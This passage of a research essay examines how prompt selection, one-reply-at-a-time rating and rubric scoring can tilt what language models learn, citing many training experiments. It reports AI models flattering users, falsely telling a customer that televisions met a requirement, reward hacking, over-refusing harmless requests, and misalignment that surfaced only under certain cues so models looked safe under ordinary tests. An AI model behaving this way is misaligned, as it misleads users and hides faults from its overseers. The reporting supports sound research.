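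To settle the practical question, researchers would need the same people to rate and compare the same answers on contested issues, and would need to repeat this with several mixtures of political views. They could then train one language model on the ratings and others on the comparisons, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and some with Nash learning, and vary which pairs each one learns from. If a lean appeared only in the models trained on comparisons, and did so for every mixture of raters and every set of pairs, that would be strong evidence that the format causes it. If the lean disappeared under Nash learning, the loss would be the more likely cause. None of the experiments on format described here measured a language model's political stance after training.

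## Choosing the prompts used in training

Before a rater can compare two answers about immigration, somebody has to decide to train the model on questions about immigration. The general objective is an average over prompts drawn from a collection $D$, which practitioners normally count as data. That is reasonable if there is a fact for the collection to match, such as which questions people will really ask the model. Choosing prompts is then like drawing a sample for a survey, which a developer can do well or badly. If there is no such fact, a developer who sets the share of each kind of prompt is deciding how much that kind matters, and that decision is part of stating the objective.

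### An average over two kinds of prompt

Suppose a single number $\theta$ determines how firmly a model commits itself to an opinion, from 0 for never to 1 for always. For practical questions, such as which of two bicycles to buy, the ideal is 1. For contested political questions, it is 0. If practical questions make up a share $s$ of the prompts and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, the average loss is

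$$L(\theta)=s(\theta-1)^2+(1-s)\theta^2.$$

Its derivative is $2(\theta-s)$, so the loss is lowest at $\theta=s$. With 95 practical prompts to 5 political ones, the model ends up at 0.95, almost as opinionated about politics as about bicycles. With an even mix, it ends up at 0.5. The ideal for each prompt and the code are the same in both cases. An engineer could also get 0.5 by keeping the 95:5 mix and multiplying the loss on political prompts by 19.

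A real network can tell bicycles from politics, so let it have separate levels, $a$ for practical questions and $b$ for political ones. Add a penalty $\lambda(a-b)^2$ as a crude stand-in for the tendency of networks to carry habits over from one kind of prompt to another. The best values then satisfy

$$a-b=\frac{s(1-s)}{s(1-s)+\lambda}.$$

| Practical share | One shared number | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0$ |
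|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 for both | 0.97 practical, 0.64 political | 1 practical, 0 political |
| 50% | 0.50 for both | 0.86 practical, 0.14 political | 1 practical, 0 political |

Developers rely on habits carrying over from training prompts to new questions, because no collection contains every question. If nothing carried over, the mix of prompts would make no difference, provided that both kinds appeared and training ran long enough.

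Selection alone can teach a model something that no single example contains. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) filtered a set of restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a high sentiment score and the others never did. Llama 3 8B learned to use ambiance as a shortcut and became less accurate on reviews with the opposite pattern. In another set, users proposed solutions to problems about greatest common divisors, and the answers praised the users and confirmed their solutions. The users were always right, so every confirmation was true, but a small Gemma model trained on this set also learned to agree with users who were wrong.

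### Where prompts come from

InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from OpenAI's API customers, so they reflected what those customers wanted from a text generator at the time. Everybody else had almost no influence on the prompts, even though later assistants built this way reached a much wider public.

Logged conversations, such as those in WildChat, come from a broader group but still leave out people who don't use chatbots or whose conversations nobody publishes. They may also contain few questions on subjects that earlier models refused to discuss, because users stop asking.

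Language models can write prompts more cheaply than people can, as they did for Alpaca. These prompts tend to resemble what the model treats as a typical request, so they probably include few muddled questions, local disputes or subjects that the model avoids.

Red-teaming sets come from people who try to provoke harmful answers. They cover dangerous subjects well but include few good-faith questions about them. A model trained on a subject mainly through hostile prompts could learn to refuse any question about it instead of only the hostile ones.

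*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such mistakes can arise. Developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, each built for one purpose. The prompts in a set often share accidental features, and the model can learn to react to those features. When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 refused a genuine educational request about the Holocaust.

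The researchers built a search tool that combines features of prompts, scores the model's answers for a chosen fault, and favours the combinations that produced the worst answers. When they searched for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 of the final prompts for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 produced one, compared with 1% for Opus 4.5. Ordinary users will see far fewer refusals, because the search was designed to find them.

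Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3 to try to trace a fault back to particular training prompts. Tülu 3 is an open model whose full training data is public, like that of Olmo 3. Outsiders can see that a certain phrasing triggers a refusal in the commercial models, but they can't inspect the prompts that may have taught the model to refuse. They also can't check what share of the training prompts concerned immigration, or who wrote them.

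### Asking people for contested questions

Developers can also recruit people to write prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes recruiting 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the census populations of Britain and the United States. Some of the participants' conversations were unguided, some were about values, and others were about controversial subjects. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because they wanted to record disagreement.

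The three types of conversation differed in how they guided the subject, but their participants came from the same pool. A developer could therefore take a sample of people that matches the census and still build quite different prompt collections from it, depending on which type of conversation to keep. In the controversy-guided conversations, a rater's view of a model that declines to give opinions can affect many labels. It would probably affect fewer in conversations where people choose their own subject, since they may ask for a recipe instead. Even with a representative sample of people, the developer still has to decide how often each subject should appear.

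### Real prompts against synthetic ones

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared training on real and synthetic prompts. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B after SFT and had it answer both kinds. The real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. An NVIDIA reward model served as the judge whose preferences the trained models should satisfy. The same reward model then compared each trained model with the starting model:

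| Prompts used in training | Win rate on new LMSYS prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Synthetic | 67.3% | 73.3% |

Each kind of training did better on one of the tests. The confidence intervals for the win rates overlap on AlpacaEval but not on the LMSYS prompts. The ranking on each test is the same by average reward, but by that measure only the AlpacaEval difference is clear.

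The starting model had already been trained on other LMSYS prompts during SFT, which may have affected the comparison. The same model also writes different answers to different prompts, so the experiment measures the combined effect of prompts and answers. And reward model scores are weak evidence of political leanings. But the reversal illustrates a general difficulty. Developers who choose a prompt mixture by its test results also have to choose a mixture of test prompts.

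### Which behaviours a model learns first

Prompt sets of equal size can influence training differently. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to say yes to statements that fit a certain persona and no to statements that don't. Each persona, such as "agreeableness" or "subscribes to Buddhism", had 500 statements of each kind. Im and Li measured how far apart the two kinds lie in the model's internal representation, which they call *preference distinguishability*. When they trained the model's last layer, the loss fell faster for personas whose two kinds of statements were farther apart.

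Their analysis of the first training step shows why. For persona $i$, let $b_i$ be the average representation of the statements that fit it minus the average representation of those that don't. The first update is proportional to $\bar b$, the average of $b_i$ over all personas, and it improves persona $i$ in proportion to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. If the personas have unequal shares $s_j$ of the prompts, $\bar b$ becomes the weighted average $\sum_j s_j b_j$.

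If two personas have differences at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1, and each gets half the prompts, the first update contributes 4.5 to the first persona and 0.5 to the second. The contributions would be equal only if the second persona had 90% of the prompts. An even mix of topics can therefore make the initial contribution for one topic nine times that for another. When Im and Li trained pairs of personas together, the loss fell faster for the persona with the larger predicted contribution, and the gap in training was wider when the predicted gap was wider.

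They warn that some political views could take priority over others for this reason. This priority depends partly on the pretrained model's representations, so the same prompts might favour one side in one model and neither in another. The experiments concern how fast models learn each topic, though, and topics learned more slowly may catch up if training lasts long enough. The experiments also use yes-or-no answers to statements, a much simpler task than writing about a contested issue.

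### The same answers under a different prompt

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts and keeps the answers, the opposite of Google DeepMind's answer swaps. If developers worry that the answers display an unwanted trait, they add an instruction to the prompts asking for that trait. When they then test the model without the instruction, it often shows the trait much less than it would after ordinary training.

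In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on solutions to mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the trained model would write all its answers that way. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the added instruction, the trained model used Spanish in about 60% of its answers and French in about 40%. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

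The researchers suspect that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. The SFT loss supports this in a simple case. Suppose the model chooses between English and Spanish, and the Spanish answer has probability $p$. Training pushes up the score for Spanish in proportion to $1-p$. If the instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 95%, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

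The result of training on a prompt can also depend on what the model learned earlier about the prompt's words. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. The effect was weaker when they taught the model a similar association between Alice and capital letters.

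Wichers and colleagues tested the method on cheating in code, the shortcut in restaurant reviews, agreement with mistaken users, and abusive replies on Reddit. Instructions that made the untrained model show more of the trait also tended to be better at keeping the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. For the divisor problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

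Later tests found that the trait often returns when the prompt contains a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time when the test used the same unusual answer format as those examples. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten training runs produced a model that did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back.

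Attempts to improve the method have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies it before fine-tuning and reports that one cue raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0.21 to 0.51. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a stratified version let less of the unwanted trait through than the ordinary one in all 36 comparisons, though three of the differences could be due to chance. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the typed instruction with a learned label, which reduced cheating in code but failed on the divisor problems and the Reddit replies.

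These experiments show that a dataset's answers alone don't determine what a model learns from it. A laboratory that audited only the answers would find no difference between the inoculated and ordinary datasets. None of the experiments tracked a stance such as support for immigration.

### Whether wide coverage is neutral

Developers might be able to avoid favouring anything by including prompts of every kind. The table of bicycles and politics gives some support for this, because a model that completely separates the two kinds of prompt gets both right whatever the mix.

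Dubiński and colleagues found that real models can behave very differently on different kinds of prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which on its own makes the model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. When ordinary chat made up 10% of the training examples, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to such questions were misaligned, far fewer than if a single shared number had determined its behaviour on every prompt. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 25%. The ordinary chat had mostly confined the misalignment to code-like contexts instead of removing it, so the model looked safe when tested on ordinary questions.

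Covering every kind of prompt requires deciding what counts as one kind. Suppose a developer lists ten political topics, including immigration, and gives each 10% of the prompts. If a colleague splits immigration into asylum, work visas and border control, the list has twelve topics, and equal shares now give immigration 25% of the prompts. Neither list is neutral, and giving every possible prompt the same weight doesn't help, because most possible strings of text are meaningless.

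Counting prompts by actual use is more promising because it refers to a fact, and it would make choosing prompts much like ordinary sampling. But developers have good reasons to depart from actual use. A question about suicide may be rare and still deserve careful training, while a model gains little from more practice on common questions it already answers well. Usage also changes with the model, because people bring more political questions to an assistant that answers them. Even a developer who follows usage exactly is making a choice, though a defensible one, to let frequency determine importance.

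Individual prompts are data in the usual sense, but the mix of prompts is part of the training objective because the model is trained to do well on average across them. Raising the share of political questions from 5% to 50% therefore changes the objective, even if the only file that changes is a dataset.

### Prompt choice under the three tests

A tilt that comes from the prompt mix fails the strict test because the test allows any possible inputs. In the invented example, a mix with 95% political questions would lower the shared number to 0.05.

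It will often fail the practical test as well. Developers can write, buy or generate prompts on almost any subject, and PRISM shows that they can ask a cross-section of the public for contested ones. A small company that has only the logs of its own product may not be able to do any of this. A manager who can replace the raters but not the prompts cannot change the tilt. If the new raters agree with the old ones about every prompt, the shared number stays at 0.95.

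The conventional test applies to a method's default settings, so the answer depends on whether the prompt mix counts as one. If it does, a skew in the mix passes the test when laboratories keep reusing the same public prompt collections, or the same benchmark-based way of mixing them, even though they could choose differently.

To measure the size of such tilts, researchers could have one model answer a large pool of prompts, then train several models on different mixtures of those prompts and answers. Every mixture would have the same number of prompts. Some would change the share of each topic, and others only who asked the questions. The researchers would then measure the models' stances on the same contested questions, using test prompts both like and unlike those in the training set. If the stances stayed the same across mixtures, the reply about wide coverage would be largely right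 for models of that size. If the stances moved with the topic shares, the developers' choice of prompts would have produced the tilt, since each prompt had the same answer in every mixture.

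## Judging one reply at a time

A training prompt is often a whole conversation up to the user's latest message, and raters usually judge only the next reply. They can see at once whether it is complete and friendly, but not whether a question to the user would have helped two messages later. If no rater can see this, hiring different raters may not stop a model from favouring complete, agreeable replies over ones that ask a question first, teach the user or disagree usefully.

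### Cutting a conversation into a context and a reply

In a conversation of $H$ turns, $x_h$ is the user's message at turn $h$, $y_h$ is the model's reply, and $s_h$ is everything up to and including $x_h$. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers commonly treat $s_H$ as one long prompt and train the model only on the last reply, $y_H$. Rafailov and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF when they tested DPO. The task becomes a *contextual bandit*, a one-step decision problem in which the learner sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, so nothing that happens after the reply affects training.

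In a real conversation, the reply also affects what the user writes next. Its full value is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{finished conversation})\mid s_h,y_h\big],$$

where $R$ scores the finished conversation and the policy $\pi$ writes the remaining replies. One-step training uses a score for the reply alone, $r(s_h,y_h)$, in place of $Q$. This does no harm if raters can foresee the rest of the conversation.

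The cut also creates a mismatch between training and use, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. Suppose another model wrote the stored conversations and always asked for missing details early on. The trained model learns to write good final replies when the conversation already contains those details. In use, it writes the early replies itself, and if it hasn't learned to ask for the details, it will have to write the final reply without them.

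### A letter to a landlord

In a hypothetical example, a tenant asks a model for a letter telling her landlord that a rent increase is illegal. The model can write the letter at once, or say that the increase may be legal and ask when her contract began. Raters give the letter 8 out of 10 and give the reply with the question 5.

If the model writes the letter, the tenant asks for a firmer version. Raters give 8 points to a firmer letter and 4 to a belated warning about the law. If the model instead asks its question, she supplies the date. The model then explains that the increase is lawful but the landlord gave too little notice, and drafts a request for a month's delay. Raters give this reply 7 points.

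| Conversation | First reply | Second reply | Average | Score once the landlord has answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, then a firmer letter | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Question, then a request for delay | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

A model that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn produces the worse conversation. Averaging the scores over both turns doesn't help, because each score still leaves out what comes after the reply.

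With a small $\beta$, training would exaggerate the difference. If a modest majority of raters who see only the first reply prefer the letter, the model could end up hardly ever asking. It could end up asking nearly every time if an equally modest majority of raters who have seen both outcomes prefer the second conversation.

### Rewarding the finished conversation

An early test of this idea, in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024), trained small models to play a teacher, while another model played a student with a preferred way of learning. One teacher was trained on a judge model's comparisons of single replies, with the judge instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. The other was trained on the judge's comparisons of finished conversations. Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the teacher trained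 on finished conversations in 55% of comparisons when the teachers had 770 million parameters and in 82% when they had 3 billion.

The researchers also tried showing the judge how the conversation continued after each reply before it chose between them. This worked no better than the instructions alone. They suspect such judgements go out of date, because the continuations come from the old model and training changes what the model would do next.

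These results concern teaching style more than learning, because the judge's instructions defined a good lesson by qualities other than whether the student understood the topic. In the same paper, a model playing a car dealer is trained to get the highest price from a customer, so rewarding later results doesn't necessarily serve the user.

Gao and colleagues' experiments separate the two effects of the cut. In their method, REFUEL, the current model holds a conversation. The method then returns to a random turn, where the model writes a different reply and continues to the end of the conversation. A reward model scores both versions. The difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in $Q$, and the model learns from this estimate.

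The experiments compared REFUEL with versions of REBEL, the single-turn algorithm it builds on, using each to train Llama 3 8B. In one test, a larger Llama model played the user. In the other, the users' questions came from a dataset and didn't change in response to the model's replies. The figures are win rates in per cent and can be compared only within a column.

| Earlier turns come from | Reward covers | Simulated user | Fixed questions |
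|---|---|---|---|
| the dataset | the last reply | 51.5 | 70.4 |
| the dataset | the rest of the conversation | 54.2 | 34.4 |
| the model itself | the last reply | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| the model itself | the rest of the conversation | 56.6 | 79.6 |

With a simulated user, having the model write the earlier turns and lengthening the horizon each added two to three points, whether or not the researchers also made the other change. With fixed questions, the longer horizon lowered the score by 36 points when the earlier turns came from the dataset but raised it by six when the model had written them. How much the history and the horizon each contribute to the result therefore varies.

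In the simulated conversations, the model trained on last replies with the dataset's histories won 60.0% of comparisons at the first turn and 48.4% at the fifth. REFUEL won 55.2% at the first and 58.6% at the fifth. This pattern would be expected if judging single replies favours qualities that show at once. With 500 test conversations, the first-turn difference could be due to chance, but the ten-point difference at the fifth turn is less likely to be.

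In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at asking questions before answering. They had GPT-4o mini play users with a goal, such as a document or a piece of code, and sampled possible continuations after each reply. The reward combined success at the task, a judge's score for interactivity and a penalty for length. In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied a complete program that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the other asked about the user's requirements. A judge rated the complete program higher for immediate helpfulness, but the questions earned a much higher reward when two or three further turns were included.

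The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. On a separate set of questions, the model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But it also answered clear questions directly less often, 72% of the time, down from 90%. Part of the change comes from explicitly rewarding interactivity. The horizon also mattered, because applying the same combination of rewards to the immediate reply gave worse results in a document-writing test.

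Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original Llama. One user of the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while some users of the new model complained that it asked them to repeat information.

### Ratings given before the outcome

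Even a rating of a whole conversation can come too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. They measured the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gives 0.8.

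When a judge model rated the service right after the conversation, training Llama 2 7B with PPO raised satisfaction, but the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though neither did. When the judge received the outcome of a simulated purchase before rating the service, satisfaction and benefit both rose. The chatbot trained with such *hindsight* said that no television met the requirement. Liang and colleagues found similar results for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and hindsight also did better in a study with human participants.

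They argue that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. The chatbot cannot influence the simulated outcome in the same way if the simulation does not depend on its claims, so even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to mislead.

In a real case from 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

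The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

This fits the suspicion that ratings of single replies reward agreeableness. But OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a run with only the thumbs ratings removed. OpenAI also describes its training as rating individual responses, yet its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy. Whether rating one reply at a time produces sycophancy therefore also depends on what the reward measures.

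### Format, horizon or cost

Models' weakness in long conversations comes partly from the format of their training data. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) report in *TURNWISE* that open training data consist mainly of single-turn examples. They had models answer ordinary test prompts both alone and after related questions and answers, then had GPT-4.1 compare each model's two replies. The reply in the longer conversation won only 38.9% of the time for Olmo 3 7B and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat.

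Adding 10,000 artificial conversations to Olmo's DPO data raised the score from 35.0% to 41.2%, and a mixture of 20,000 raised it to 44.2%. The preference pairs still concerned only the final reply, so this improvement didn't require a longer horizon. The test measures the quality of one reply, so the higher score is weak evidence about values.

Training for a single correct answer can also make a model repeat its mistakes. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with one attempt at each. When the model later had five attempts, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of the cases it failed. The researchers attribute this to training that concentrates probability on a few answers. For example, two independent attempts agree 50% of the time if a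 model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and 82% of the time if the split is 90–10.

Training the 3-billion-parameter model with up to five attempts, and the message to try again after each error, raised its success rate within five attempts from 79.7% to 88.5%. But users never object to a correct answer in this training, so a model might also learn to change its answer whenever somebody objects.

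The one-attempt models were stubborn, while the GPT-4o update was too agreeable. Rewards for single replies can apparently encourage either fault, depending on whether they measure correctness or users' approval.

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that multi-turn training alone does not prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score without giving better replies. They trained a Qwen model as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. In single-turn training, the counsellor's score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. Training on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient led to the same rise and fall, and to some of the same habits, such as asking several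 questions in one reply.

This result is evidence that letting a model continue its own conversations is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the horizon, because the reward model still scored each reply separately and the researchers averaged the scores. In the tenant example, that average also favours the worse conversation. The stacked questions show that judging single replies can encourage a model to ask too many questions as well as too few.

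Cost helps explain why developers still judge one reply at a time. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 for a conversation that lasted about 28 minutes on average. Bhatia and colleagues took roughly 61,000 comparisons from each preference dataset. Producing two conversations for each of that many comparisons would cost about $1.2 million at the same price, which a large laboratory could afford but many research groups could not. Simulated users are much cheaper, but someone has to decide how patiently they respond to questions, and that affects whether asking is worthwhile.

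### Which tests the tilt passes

A tilt towards complete and agreeable replies fails the strict test, because judging one reply at a time would instead reward clarifying questions or polite objections if every rater preferred them.

The result of the practical test depends largely on what raters could know. Developers can recruit people who value questions, and the psychologists' preferences seem to have had that effect. Changing raters would do much less to prevent the false claim that a television has 8K resolution, because nobody can check it from the conversation alone. A bias towards such reassuring claims could persist under any realistic change of raters, but it might disappear if the developer showed raters the product's features or the result of the purchase.

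The tilt counts as conventional when it results from judging only the next reply, because that practice is a default developers could replace. Alternatives such as REFUEL or hindsight feedback require longer simulations or more expensive ratings.

None of these experiments measured a model's stance on a contested issue. To test whether the horizon affects it, researchers could have the same people discuss such issues with a model and judge it after one reply, after the whole conversation and again a week later. They would then train one model on each set of judgements, using sets of equal size and conversation histories that the model itself had written. If the models trained on later judgements disagreed with users more often, whatever the raters' politics, the horizon would be the likely cause. If this happened only with some groups of raters, the effect would also depend on the raters'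 values.

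## Scoring answers with rubrics and checklists

Suppose a doctor writes the criterion "The answer advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days," and a program gives three points to every answer that meets it. The sentence is then text, like much training data, but it is also part of the calculation of the reward $r$. A model trained this way might tell too many people to see a doctor. Whether this bias is structural depends on which parts a developer can replace: the sentence, the three points, or the rule that adds them to the points for other criteria.

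### From criteria to a reward

A person or a language model writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. The model being trained answers the prompt several times, and a judge model checks which criteria each answer meets. A program combines the results into a score for each answer, which an algorithm such as GRPO uses to train the model.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this procedure to about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers, at an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the *explicit* version of their method, the judge's verdict $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't,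 and the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Checking the result of a mathematics problem with a program is rubric scoring with a single criterion. In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10, so no formula weighs the criteria against each other.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested the medical model on HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations about health with scoring rubrics written by doctors. The implicit version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose judge gave marks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The implicit version had a smaller advantage over a model whose judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The explicit version did worse than the implicit one,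 and they comment that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle.

### Checklists that choose the winning answer

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses similar lists earlier, to prepare data for DPO. In its method, called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, each item is a yes-or-no question about the answer, with a weight from 0 to 100.

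The researchers compared two ways of generating checklist items. In the direct method, a language model turns the user's instruction into questions. In the candidate-based method, four smaller models answer the instruction, and a larger model then lists the ways an answer could fail. When the researchers compared checklists for 50 instructions by hand, the candidate-based ones scored higher for covering what matters (82 against 74) and for testing one thing at a time (90 against 68).

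A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rates each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item 25 times, and the researchers average the ratings. A program also checks items about countable things, such as the number of commas. Of two answers, the one with the higher weighted average over all items wins. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and train on them with DPO. The instructions come from WildChat, and the checklists come from a set of 130,000.

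The table compares the results with those of DPO on pairs labelled by Skywork, a leading reward model:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training | After training with checklists | After training with Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model meets detailed requirements, and the last two test general helpfulness. Checklists also raised the average on a fifth benchmark, IFEval, from 77.3 to 78.6, and no other method in the comparison improved on all five. With directly generated checklists, the FollowBench score was 72.8, so how the items were written affected that score, though it made no real difference on InFoBench.

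The DPO training file contains prompts with preferred and rejected answers, but no checklist. Here the rubric is used to produce data, whereas Gunjal and colleagues use the same kind of text to compute the reward during training.

The checklists were weak on safety. On a standard test of reward models, they picked the safer answer in 71.4% of comparisons, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method does not replace safety training. A likely reason is that the items come from the user's instruction, so a faithful checklist for a harmful instruction describes how to carry it out. That would push a model towards compliance even if the items were well written.

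### The weights and the rule that combines them

A rubric's content is what the criteria ask for and how much each one counts. Its structure includes the yes-or-no format and the rule for combining verdicts. In an example that separates the two, a patient describes a symptom, and the rubric gives 5 points for accuracy, 3 for advice to see a doctor and 2 for warmth. Answer A is accurate and advises seeing a doctor, but is cold. Answer B is accurate and warm, but doesn't mention a doctor. The last column uses the tilting formula with the scores divided by 10, $\beta=0.1$, and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

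| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 5, 3 and 2 | 8 | 7 | 73% |
| The two smaller weights exchanged | 7 | 8 | 27% |
| An answer that misses any criterion scores 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Swapping the two smaller weights changes the content and reverses the result. The veto rule in the last row keeps the criteria but changes the structure, and the two answers tie. With a narrower veto, which gives 0 only to answers that don't mention a doctor, the model would write answer A more than 99.9% of the time. Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that meets every item on the checklist. This is the full veto rule, but they train on a weighted average.

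Accuracy has the largest weight in the rubric, but it had no influence on these results because both answers are accurate. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so a criterion that every answer in the group meets adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. A criterion's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how much the model's answers differ on it. As training brings the model closer to always answering accurately, the criteria with smaller weights have more influence on what it learns.

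The size of the gap between scores can also cancel out. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of GRPO that divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half the group gives answer A and half gives answer B, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores are 8 and 7 or 8 and 0. A doctor who chose weights of 3 and 2 to express a mild preference would then get the same first update as one who demanded a veto.

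Gunjal and colleagues found that exact weights mattered little for overall quality. Their model scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset without importance labels and 37.2% with them. But the weights could still matter where two values conflict, because a model can give up warmth for caution without changing its total score.

### What a list of separate checks leaves out

Adding up points assumes that each criterion is worth the same whatever else the answer contains. Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller that is dangerous for people with liver disease. The invented values below show how good each kind of answer is, out of 10:

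| | Gives the warning | Omits the warning |
|---|---|---|
| States the dose | 10 | 0 |
| Doesn't state the dose | 5 | 4 |

Stating the dose adds 5 points if the answer includes the warning and subtracts 4 if it doesn't, so no single weight for stating the dose can produce both effects.

The rubric's author could write one criterion that requires the dose and the warning together, but guides to writing rubrics generally advise against this. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) requires criteria to be self-contained and *atomic*, meaning that each tests only one thing. Its judge sees only the answer and one criterion at a time, without the prompt. One practical reason for such rules is that judges sometimes give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some of them. This happened in 36% of the cases of wrongly given credit classified in *Reward Hacking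 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Rubric authors therefore often have to choose between criteria that judges apply reliably and criteria that express how values depend on one another.

Criteria must also be checkable. A judge can easily verify that an answer gives two arguments for more immigration and two against, but an answer would get full marks even if the arguments on one side were strong and those on the other were feeble. The criterion "treats both sides fairly" addresses this problem, but two judges may reasonably disagree about whether an answer meets it.

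A rubric gives no credit for qualities it doesn't list. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as constants. Only the formulas will stay correct if somebody later edits the sheet, but the rubric has no criterion for that, so both attempts get the same score. The paper's system compares several attempts and adds criteria for the differences it finds. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics written from the task alone. Part of the gain may come from information about the correct spreadsheet, which only the paper's system received.

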